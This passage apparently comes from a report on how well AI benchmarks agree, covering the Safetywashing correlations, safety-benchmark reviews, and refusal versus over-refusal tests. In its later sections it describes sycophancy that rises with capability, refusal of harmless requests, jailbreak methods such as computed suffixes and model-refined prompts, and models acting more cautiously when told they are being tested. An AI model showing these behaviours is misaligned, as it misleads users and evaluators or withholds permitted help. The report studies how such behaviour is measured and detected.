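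Some of the agreement between tasks may also come from how the researchers built the test. They used a Qwen model to write most of the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models took nine of the top ten places. After adjusting for model size, Qwen models led by an average of 8.7 points on tasks that compared answers with a reference, but by only 2.7 points on the two that did not. Gabburo and colleagues conclude that part of the Qwen lead reflects a similarity in style to the reference answers. A style that raises scores on many tasks also raises the correlations between them, but it may not help users.

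#### The same tasks in another language

Changing the language had far less effect on the ranking than changing the task. German was the weakest language for 42 of the 45 models, and English was the strongest for 34, but the same models tended to do well in both. Among 24 of the models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the published averages in English and German have a correlation of 0.97. A high correlation is more likely here because the scores are averaged over many tasks and the models vary widely in overall quality.

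All five languages are European, use the Latin script and have plenty of text available for training, so they are fairly close targets. Gabburo and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other scripts or to languages with few resources. A model can do well in English and German because its developer had a lot of text in both, so its rank in those languages gives little reason to expect the same rank in Khmer or Tigrinya. The gap between languages did not clearly shrink in larger models, so a buyer cannot count on size to close it.

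### Giving every model the same preparation

Models may rank differently on two tests because they have different abilities, or because their developers trained some of them on material like one of the tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving every model the same preparation. For each of the 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned all 61 models on that benchmark's training questions and tested them on its separate test questions.

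The rankings agreed much better after equal preparation. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell by about half, from 24% to 12%.

Agreement changed most for NQ-Open, in which models answer factual questions without a list of options. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before the extra training to 0.74 after it. Its agreement with GSM8K, the word-problem test, rose from 0.06 to 0.62. After training, agreement averaged 0.79 within categories and 0.75 across them, so the subject still made little difference.

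Showing each model five solved examples with each question, without training, raised the average tau to 0.61. This suggests that some models had done poorly simply because they were unfamiliar with the test format. Noise from small test sets explains little of the original disagreement, since tau before training was 0.51 across the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions.

#### What fine-tuning measures

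The fine-tuning could have created the agreement by favouring models that responded well to one procedure. The same doubt applies to the results on the practical image datasets.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text published in 2025, after all the models had been released. This measure, called perplexity, uses no benchmark questions. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after it, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51. The analysis excluded Google's Gemma models because the software measured their perplexity unreliably.

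Much of that "something" is probably scale. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the main component of their scores after fine-tuning rose with the amount of computation used to train them. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower:

| Size in billions of parameters | Mean tau as released | Mean tau after equal training |
|---|---|---|
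| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Range restriction should cause some decline, and some groups contain only a few models. But buyers often choose between models of similar size, because size largely determines the cost of running them. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, equal training increased the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 60% to 64%.

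The choice of benchmarks may also have made the rankings look more consistent than they are. Zhang and colleagues left out one test, PAWS, because its ranking before fine-tuning ran opposite to nearly all the others, which they attributed to an unusual prompt. They left out five more because over a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. These decisions are understandable, but they exclude the kinds of test on which rankings might still have disagreed.

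Giving models the same further training does not always preserve their ranking. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained small models on nine mixtures of text and code, then gave them all the same instruction training. The correlation between scores before and after this second stage, averaged over 20 benchmarks, was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with one billion. On WinoGrande, the correlation among the smaller models was -0.31, so the mixtures that did better before instruction training tended to do worse after it.

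With only nine mixtures, any single correlation is very uncertain. The models in each comparison were also the same size, whereas size is what best separates Zhang and colleagues' models. But developers comparing training data also choose between models of the same size, and even on the same benchmark, the ranking before further training only moderately predicted the ranking afterwards.

#### Potential and performance as released

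The fine-tuning experiment is good evidence that uneven preparation causes a substantial part of the disagreement between benchmarks. The implications for a buyer depend on whether the buyer will train the model.

A company with thousands of labelled examples of its own task can fine-tune whichever model it chooses. It should care about a model's potential, so a ranking made after equal training is more relevant to it. But most users take a model as its developer released it. They benefit from a model that has been better prepared for their task, even if a rival could have caught up with the same training. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as released to judge whether they are ready for use.

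The hospital is in the second position. It has 300 alerts, but Zhang and colleagues required a benchmark to have at least 1,000 training examples, and any alerts used for training could not also be used for testing. Some commercial developers also make it hard to fine-tune their models.

Equal training is also unsuitable for measuring a propensity. If the hospital trained every candidate to pass on doubtful alerts and then tested them, it would learn which model picked up the habit best, not which one had it before training.

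### When a general score is enough

A general score is most useful for narrowing a long list of models. At the correlation of 0.66 that Gabburo and colleagues found between document tasks, a model that leads another by two standard deviations on one task has about an 89% chance of leading on the other. A buyer should still check for specialised models before dropping the low scorers, since a model with a low average can be excellent at transcription.

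The hospital can choose among the remaining models by trusting the general score or by running a local test. Suppose again that the candidates' true accuracy on its alerts is around 80%, with a standard deviation of three points. Under the normal assumption, a test on 300 alerts would put 79% of pairs of models in the right order. To do as well, the general score would need a correlation of about 0.79 with true performance on the alerts among the shortlisted models alone. A correlation that high is unlikely, given the results for models of similar size.

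Even a small test can be worthwhile. With 50 alerts, the hospital would get about 66% of pairs right, and a general score would need a correlation of 0.47 to do as well. The hospital can also combine its test with the general score, giving the general score more weight when there are few alerts.

A local test is most justified when the task requires the model to do something with its answer that the benchmark does not, such as keep it within a length limit or pass a case to a human. It is less justified when the task closely resembles the benchmark in form, the candidate models differ greatly in general ability, or a wrong choice would be easy to reverse.

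## Capability scores compared with safety benchmarks

If safety tests rank models much as capability tests do, a developer could raise its safety scores just by building a more capable model and present the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice and measures how closely common safety benchmarks follow general capability.

The study covered 26 instruction-tuned chat models and, separately, 27 base models. All had openly available weights and between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced them, so the method and the broad pattern matter more than the exact figures.

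### From twelve benchmarks to one score

The method has four steps:

1. Put the capability results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.
2. Standardise each column to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of the 12 standardised scores vary as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, and it serves as the model's capability score.
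4. Turn every safety score so that higher means safer, then calculate its Spearman correlation with the capability score.

Among the chat models, the first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores. For base models the figure was 78.3%.

The weights matter less than the procedure suggests. If b benchmarks have an average correlation of r̄ with one another, a plain average of the standardised scores accounts for a share of the variation equal to

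(1 + (b - 1)r̄)/b

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between the capability benchmarks for chat models. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 70%, almost the same as the principal component. Ranking the models by average score would therefore probably have given much the same results.

The capability score also correlates closely with the amount of computation used in training, with a rank correlation of 0.965 among base models.

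Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for judging the size of a correlation. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.675 on average, and mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.40 as low.

### The results for chat models

The last column of the table shows the share of model pairs in which the more capable model also has the better safety score. These shares are calculated from the correlations, under the normal assumption used earlier.

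| Test | What a high score means | rho with capability | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 81% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | It picks the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 | 81% |
| MT-Bench | A judging model likes its answers in conversation | 0.79 | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | It decides alike for people of different age, gender and race | 0.33 | 61% |
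| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | 60% |
| Jailbreaks with computed suffixes (GCG) | It resists strings of text optimised to make it comply | -0.28 | 40% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists prompts that users devised | -0.31 | 39% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It does not fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | -0.37 | 37% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another model (TAP) | It resists prompts that an attacking model keeps improving | -0.43 | 35% |
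| MACHIAVELLI | It does little harm to others in text-adventure games | -0.50 | 33% |
| Sycophancy | It does not repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.67 | 26% |
| WMDP: chemistry, cybersecurity, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons or attacks | -0.81 to -0.88 | 15% to 19% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful.

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability about as closely as SAT scores correlate with ACT scores. Two other tests, both used in research on supervising very capable systems, show similarly close correlations. The correlation is 0.78 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.89 for QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

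WMDP is also an exam, with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Its correlations with general capability are negative only because Ren and colleagues count a right answer as less safe. Without that reversal they would be 0.81 to 0.88, so hazardous knowledge follows general capability at least as closely as moral knowledge does.

The correlations in the middle of the table are hard to distinguish from zero. With 26 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant. None of the three bias tests reaches that threshold, and of the three kinds of jailbreak, only TAP does, narrowly. The models also aren't independent, since eight of the 26 are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

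By contrast, the approximate 95% interval for the sycophancy benchmark's correlation with capability excludes zero (-0.84 to -0.38), so the more capable of these models did tend to agree with the user more. MACHIAVELLI's interval also excludes zero (-0.74 to -0.14), though scores on it differed little between models.

Correlations with capability scores shrink towards zero for bias and jailbreaks, as they would if rankings simply became less useful when the target was less like the source benchmark. That does not explain the result for sycophancy, where benchmark scores correlate negatively with capability. Picking the less capable of two of these chat models would have given the less sycophantic one about 74% of the time.

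The correlation with capability fell across one group of tests, RuLES, which checks whether a model follows stated rules. It was 0.42 in simple cases, 0.24 when users made unrelated requests, and 0.16 when users tried to trick the model into breaking a rule.

In their appendix, Ren and colleagues list a test of behaviour whose inverse relation with capability is nearly as strong as those for hazardous knowledge. The test is part of CybersecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, and measures how often a model's code suggestions are safe. This rate had a correlation of -0.86 with capability. Another part measures how often models respond safely to requests connected with cyberattacks, and its correlation with capability was +0.40. More capable models therefore tended to do worse on the first part and better on the second, so a buyer concerned about "cybersecurity" in general would draw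 opposite conclusions from the two.

### One subject, two kinds of scoring

Small changes to a test can also alter its correlation with capability.

BBQ describes two people and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so. In the other version, the text states the answer. Scores correlate with capability at -0.37 on the ambiguous questions and 0.77 on those with a stated answer. BBQ includes the second version as a reading-comprehension comparison for the first. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the second version as a safety measure, and a model can improve on it just by reading better.

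TruthfulQA shows a similar contrast when the same 817 questions are scored in different ways. When chat models choose answers from a list, the correlation with capability scores is 0.81. When they write their own answers and a judging model checks only whether these are true, the correlation is 0.33, perhaps because "I have no comment" counts as true. It rises to 0.73 when the answers must be both true and informative.

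Tests of "adversarial robustness" also differ widely in how they correlate with capability. Some make ordinary language questions harder, for example by adding typing errors or choosing questions that earlier models got wrong. Two of these tests, ANLI and AdvGLUE, had correlations of 0.82 and 0.66 with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative correlation. Among image models, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered but difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was -0.42 for accuracy on pictures that an attacker had altered slightly using the network's own calculations.

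### A calibration score that mostly measures accuracy

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. For the hospital, calibration is the property closest to reliably handing over doubtful alerts.

Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Root-mean-square calibration error (RMS error) groups the answers by stated confidence, then takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

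If each answer is either right or wrong, and q is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, then

Brier score = (RMS error)² + average of q(1 - q)

Only the first term is about calibration. The second, called the refinement term, becomes small when the model is usually right. Suppose three models always state the same confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | RMS error | Brier score |
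|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Model C's stated confidence is close to 100%, but it is wrong one time in ten. Its Brier score is still far better than that of model B, whose stated confidence matches its accuracy perfectly.

The measured results fit this arithmetic. Across chat models, Brier score on MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for RMS error (both measures were reversed so that higher is better). For image models on ImageNet, the figures were 0.98 and 0.15. A developer who reported a better Brier score as evidence of better calibration would mostly be reporting higher accuracy. The problem is smaller within a single model, because adjusting its stated confidence usually has little effect on its accuracy.

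Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS error, but their evidence that it is independent of accuracy is weaker than the MMLU figure suggests. On two other question sets, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39.

RMS error also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence helps the hospital find the doubtful alerts. A model that is right on 80% of alerts and always reports 80% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for every alert. Another model might report 100% confidence on half of the alerts and be right on all of them, then report 60% on the rest and be right on 60% of those. Its accuracy is also 80% and its RMS error is also zero. Only the Brier score differs, at 0.16 for the first model and 0.12 for the second. This difference comes from the refinement term, which also makes the score depend on accuracy.

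### Knowledge and propensity

Ren and colleagues suggest that some safety tests follow capability because they measure knowledge, while others don't because they measure propensity. ETHICS tests knowledge of what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities. A more capable model knows more about ethics, just as it knows more about chemistry, but it won't necessarily act on that knowledge.

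They warn that a test of propensities may still turn out to measure capability, and that nobody should rely on the distinction between the two without calculating the correlation. Their own results include exceptions. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, both test how a model behaves in conversation, but their scores have correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability, presumably because people and judging models like competent answers. ETHICS tests knowledge, yet its section on duties and obligations has a correlation of only 0.39.

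Jailbreak results also reflect both safety and capability. A model can score well because it refuses a harmful request or because it is too weak to carry it out. Weak models may therefore score well partly because they can't carry out the request, which would lower the correlation between capability and safety scores even if every model were equally willing to comply.

Still, the distinction sorts most of the table correctly, which conflicts somewhat with another of the paper's conclusions. Ren and colleagues argue that verbal reasoning about safety is a poor guide to these correlations, and even call alignment theory counterproductive for directing machine-learning research. They give intuitive arguments for and against work in most of the areas they study and show that these arguments do not settle the matter. But they did not ask anyone to predict the correlations in advance, so the paper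 does not measure how accurate informed people's guesses would have been. It makes a good case for calculating the correlation, which takes little effort, but its case against theory is weaker.

### Objections

The correlations might come from safety training. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more effort into making them safe. A positive correlation would then reflect developers' habits and be weak evidence that capability itself produces good scores.

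The base models provide a partial check because developers do most safety training at a later stage.

| Test | rho with capability, 27 base models | rho with capability, 26 chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | -0.37 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | -0.79 | -0.31 |
| Jailbreaks refined by another model | -0.79 | -0.43 |
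| MACHIAVELLI, harm to others | -0.48 | -0.50 |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | 0.08 | -0.53 |
| Sycophancy | -0.66 | -0.67 |

Scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlate with capability in base models too, so safety training cannot be the main reason for the correlation. The negative correlation between sycophancy and capability is just as strong without safety training.

The objection is stronger for jailbreaks. The inverse relation is much weaker in chat models than in base models, probably because developers trained chat models to refuse, which narrowed the gap in compliance between more and less capable models. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally does not change much with base models, which is true for the exam-like tests but not for jailbreaks, ambiguous questions or ethical violations in games.

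These differences lead to a second objection, that a correlation describes a particular set of past models, not a fixed property of the test. If every developer removed hazardous knowledge from its largest models, the correlation for WMDP could change sign even if its questions stayed the same. Somebody could also deliberately lower a correlation by including more models with unusual safety training. The choice of models made a large difference in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), where one agent-safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models and only 0.16 across 20.

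Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that developers keep recalculating the correlations as training methods change, and they suggest that a good safety technique would tie a safety property to capability, so that later models acquire it automatically. On this view, the correlation is a useful description of current models, but it cannot support the claim that sycophancy must rise with capability.

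A test whose scores rise with capability can still measure something important. A hospital has good reason to prefer a model that avoids medical misconceptions, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues reply that if a property improves anyway as models become more capable, researchers can do more good by working on problems that will persist. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend research money, but it gives a buyer no reason to drop the test. A high correlation means only that the test and capability scores rank models in a similar order, and even the top-ranked model may make too many mistakes.

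The correlation of 0.82 between capability and ETHICS ranks leaves about a third of the variation in those ranks unexplained. That third could be noise or a real difference in moral judgement, and Ren and colleagues do not separate the two. They acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a test good. A test that gave out scores at random would have a correlation near zero with capability and everything else. They advise designing safety benchmarks that do not follow capability, but those benchmarks also need to give consistent results and predict some behaviour people care about.

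The panel spans a very wide range of ability. Models of similar size would span a narrower range, which would weaken the strong correlations at both ends of the table. Ren and colleagues also left most closed models out of the main analysis, mainly because they couldn't obtain the probabilities that some tests require. When they recalculated the capability scores with OpenAI's GPT-4o included, it scored clearly higher than every open model they had tested.

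### An audit of ten newer models

Desai and colleagues test newer models and find that safety benchmarks with the same label agree with each other less than capability benchmarks do. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) looks directly at capability and safety in ten more recent models, four closed and six open. Ulurmak and Kurban collect published results and convert them to a scale from zero to one, where higher is better.

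Capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while scores for resisting jailbreaks over 100 attempts ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 scored 0.95 against a single attempt and 0.40 against 100, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 0.84 and 0.52. The better choice depends on how persistent the buyer expects attackers to be.

The capability and safety scores come from different tests with different units, so their ranges are not comparable. A narrow range of capability scores and a wide range of safety scores therefore do not show that leading models are nearly equal in capability and very unequal in safety. A harder capability test could have produced much larger differences between the same models.

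The data are also sparse. Ulurmak and Kurban mark 13 of the 70 basic scores as estimates, and their separate list of sources shows a directly reported value for resistance to 100 attempts for only two of the ten models. They describe the audit as an illustration and find that the relation between capability and this resistance could be negative, zero or positive. Their rounded scores give a correlation of 0.23, with a 95% interval of roughly -0.47 to 0.75.

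On sycophancy, the same scores give a correlation of 0.55, meaning that the more capable models were less sycophantic. Ren and colleagues found the opposite, with a correlation of -0.67. Developers may have begun to train against sycophancy since 2024, which could explain the difference. But the interval for the newer result runs from about -0.13 to 0.87, and the two results come from different tests, so the audit cannot establish that the relation has reversed. The newer result is still a reason not to assume that the older one holds.

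### What safety benchmarks usually test

The correlations depend on which safety tests exist for researchers to use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that most have a similar form:

| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 89% |
| Tests only risks that its makers had already defined | 81% |
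| Relies on pass-or-fail rates as its main or only measure | 79% |
| Examines single exchanges, without a longer conversation | 68% |
| States which risks it covers and which it leaves out | 34% |

Many safety benchmarks share the format of a capability exam. This may be one reason why around half of those that Ren and colleagues examined correlate strongly with capability, since capability tests also agreed more when they shared a format. Yu and colleagues did not calculate correlations, so their review cannot confirm this explanation. Format is also not the only factor, because jailbreak tests often use fixed prompts and pass-or-fail scoring, yet their scores do not rise with capability.

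Yu and colleagues focus more on the gap between benchmark scores and actual harm. A benchmark's makers turn an idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number. Each step can lose information, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

Pass-or-fail rates can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 100 requests for insults and 100 for help with serious crimes. One model complies with ten requests for insults and none for help with crimes, so it fails 5% of the test. Another complies with two of each and fails 2%. The second model ranks as safer, although most people would consider its two serious failures worse than the first model's ten insults. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

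The risk a system poses in use also depends on how often dangerous situations arise. Yu and colleagues estimate that, when this frequency is included, two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ in risk by a factor of ten. A safety benchmark can therefore be quite independent of capability and still fail to rank models by the harm they would cause.

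## Agreement among safety benchmarks

A buyer can reasonably use a safety score to predict how a model will behave in untested situations only if existing safety tests agree to some extent. If the tests rank the same models in conflicting orders, the models' ranking on an untested behaviour cannot match all of them.

Psychologists check whether tests of the same thing agree (convergent validity) and whether tests of different things agree less (discriminant validity). After sorting AI benchmarks into 11 concepts, Desai and colleagues used those concepts to apply both checks.

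### Same label, different rankings

The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, formatting mistakes distorted the rankings. For example, one prompt required a one-word answer even for 52 questions whose correct answer had two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

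On the remaining 48 benchmarks, tests of the same capability concept ranked the models consistently, but tests of refusal, safety detection and bias did not. Correlations within each of these three concepts varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. On average, the correlation between two tests of the same capability concept was 0.29 higher than between two tests of the same safety concept. Old, weak models do not explain this gap, which was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones.

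Except in summarisation, two tests of different capabilities correlated as strongly as two tests of the same capability, so the agreement among capability tests has little to do with their labels. It probably comes from general ability, whose effect Desai and colleagues did not remove. The safety tests either have no equally strong common cause or have one that raises some scores and lowers others.

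### One trait or two

Two benchmarks can give similar totals for different reasons, so Desai and colleagues also compared answers to single questions. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a trait level, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The probability that the model passes the question is

1/(1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

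On a question with b = 0 and a = 1, a model at θ = 1 passes 73% of the time and a model at θ = -1 passes 27% of the time. If a is 3, they pass 95% and 5% of the time, so the question separates the two models more sharply. Software estimates a, b and θ together from a table of passes and failures. On a safety test, a pass is whatever response the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal, so θ may be a tendency instead of an ability.

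Desai and colleagues used the simplest version, in which every question has the same discrimination. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted them first with one trait per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate trait for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. The table shows how much using separate traits improved this score.

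| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Both test knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both test reasoning | 0.016 |
| One tests knowledge, the other reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both test the same capability concept (average) | 0.012 |
| Both test over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both test refusal | 0.021 |
| Both test the same safety concept (average) | 0.032 |
| One tests refusal, the other over-refusal | 0.062 |
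| One tests ethics, the other a capability | 0.012 |

A single trait predicts answers on an ethics test and a capability test about as well as it predicts answers on two capability tests. This is consistent with the close link that Ren and colleagues found between ETHICS and capability. Refusal tests also have more in common than safety tests usually do, since the gain for them is below the safety average. Tests of some other safety concepts must therefore have less in common.

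The gains look small partly because a question's difficulty already predicts many answers, regardless of which model is answering. The assumption that every question distinguishes between models equally well is also doubtful.

### How the scoring affects agreement

Desai and colleagues next tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a concept or because they share a scoring format. Across pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, they estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each raised the correlation between the two rankings. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match to a stored answer, and scoring by a judging model), the coefficient was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for concept. When they only distinguished scoring by a judging model from all other scoring, it was 0.53 for format and slightly negative for concept.

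In these data, a test's format is closely tied to the concept it measures. All but one of the refusal tests use a judging model, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests do. The second result may therefore mostly show that reasoning tests agree with comprehension tests and that neither agrees with refusal tests.

The one exception is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a benchmark that uses both open and multiple-choice questions to test how models handle harmful requests. This version grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with the other refusal tests. Its correlation with questions from the American law-school admission test was 0.50. This pattern would be expected if question format affects scores, but it comes from a single benchmark.

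The bias tests provide better evidence because several of them score race and gender separately. The average correlation between the race and gender scores from the same test was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between different tests of bias against the same group. Since no correlation exceeds 1, the second average was at most 0.28. Random noise probably doesn't explain this low agreement, because versions of the same test clustered together.

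#### A bias test that follows reasoning

BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, may measure reasoning ability as well as bias. One item reads, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the text does not say. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

BBQ accuracy's absolute correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). But bias tests correlate so weakly with one another that even a modest reasoning component can make one correlate more strongly with reasoning tests. The result is therefore better evidence that BBQ accuracy cannot serve as a general measure of bias than that it measures only reasoning. Even so, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI used for GPT-5 and Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

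Another fairness test asks the model to predict, from a description of a person, whether he or she earns more than $50,000 a year, then compares the predictions across races and sexes. A model that knows more about actual income inequality may show larger gaps and so score worse. Scores on this test did correlate more strongly with knowledge than with bias, but Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after looking at the same correlations, so they probably overstate the statistical significance.

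Refusals can also distort a test of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer, and wrong answers count as safe on this test. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has it but declines to share it.

### Refusal and over-refusal

The clearest conflict is between refusal tests, which score a model higher for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal tests, which score it higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Across Desai and colleagues' models, rankings on the two kinds of test had an average correlation of -0.42.

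A simple statistical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses requests that score above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. Scores for harmful requests are also normally distributed with standard deviation one, but have a higher mean, d.

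| Language model | d | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 93% |
| Moderate | 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 84% |
| Strict | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| More discerning | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 93% |

The first three differ only in strictness, so their rankings on the two tests are exactly opposite. The fourth is better at telling the requests apart and does well on both. The inverse correlation therefore suggests that current models differ more in strictness than in discernment, but models with better discernment could avoid the trade-off. The correlation was -0.51 among models released before October 2024 and -0.30 among later ones. This change may reflect some progress in discernment, but with only 26 or 27 models in each group, it could be chance.

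The large gain from adding a second trait for refusal and over-refusal does not show that the two are separate, because in the one-trait version a higher trait level always makes a pass more likely on both tests. That version can describe a single trait that helps on one test and hurts on the other only if the analyst first reverses one set of scores, as Desai and colleagues did when they compared privacy and unsafe behaviour with capability.

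### Three factors, or perhaps two

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that refusal and over-refusal do look like opposite ends of one trait. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's trait level on each benchmark. Unlike Desai and colleagues, they let discrimination vary between questions, and they rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks.

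They then carried out a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could produce the correlations among the eight trait levels. This step used the 134 models with complete data. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks mark answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Judging models |
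| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, correlated negatively with both (-0.67 to -0.77). Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm.

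The third factor is the least certain. Some criteria for choosing the number of factors favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as firmly established. The third factor's name may also be misleading. AdvBench, like HarmBench, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet the two belong to different factors. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by matching phrases. Their shared factor may partly reflect this scoring method, as Desai and colleagues' results on format would suggest.

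Such a mixture makes an average safety score hard to interpret. With every benchmark scored so that higher is better, the average correlation is only 0.10 among all eight and -0.18 among just HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the correlation among those three to 0.78. Their average is then very consistent, but models score higher for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness, which few buyers want to maximise.

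A consistent trait can be measured with few questions. About ten questions, each chosen based on earlier answers, gave rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that this shows a short test can reproduce the results of a long one, but doesn't show that either predicts safety in use.

They also used the method to look for models that behave differently when tested. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only on some questions. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, checking for unusual patterns of answers caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with caution throughout. A model that is cautious throughout a test looks much like one that is normally strict. Comparing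 the model's trait level with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout, but the earlier estimate has to be trustworthy.

### Inside one refusal test

Even a single refusal test can mix several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Four of its datasets test whether models decline harmful requests. Average pass rates on three of them were 92% to 94%, which left little difference between models. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, separated the models well enough to analyse.

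The data covered 81 models and 398 requests: 199 direct ones, 99 set in a longer context, and 100 for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared how well different versions of item response theory predicted hidden answers. The best single-trait version gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, and one with a separate trait for each kind of request gave them 77% (converted from the published log-losses). The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60.

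Copyright is probably different because reproducing a protected text depends largely on what a model has memorised. A model that fails only on copyright can have the same overall score as one that helps with more dangerous requests.

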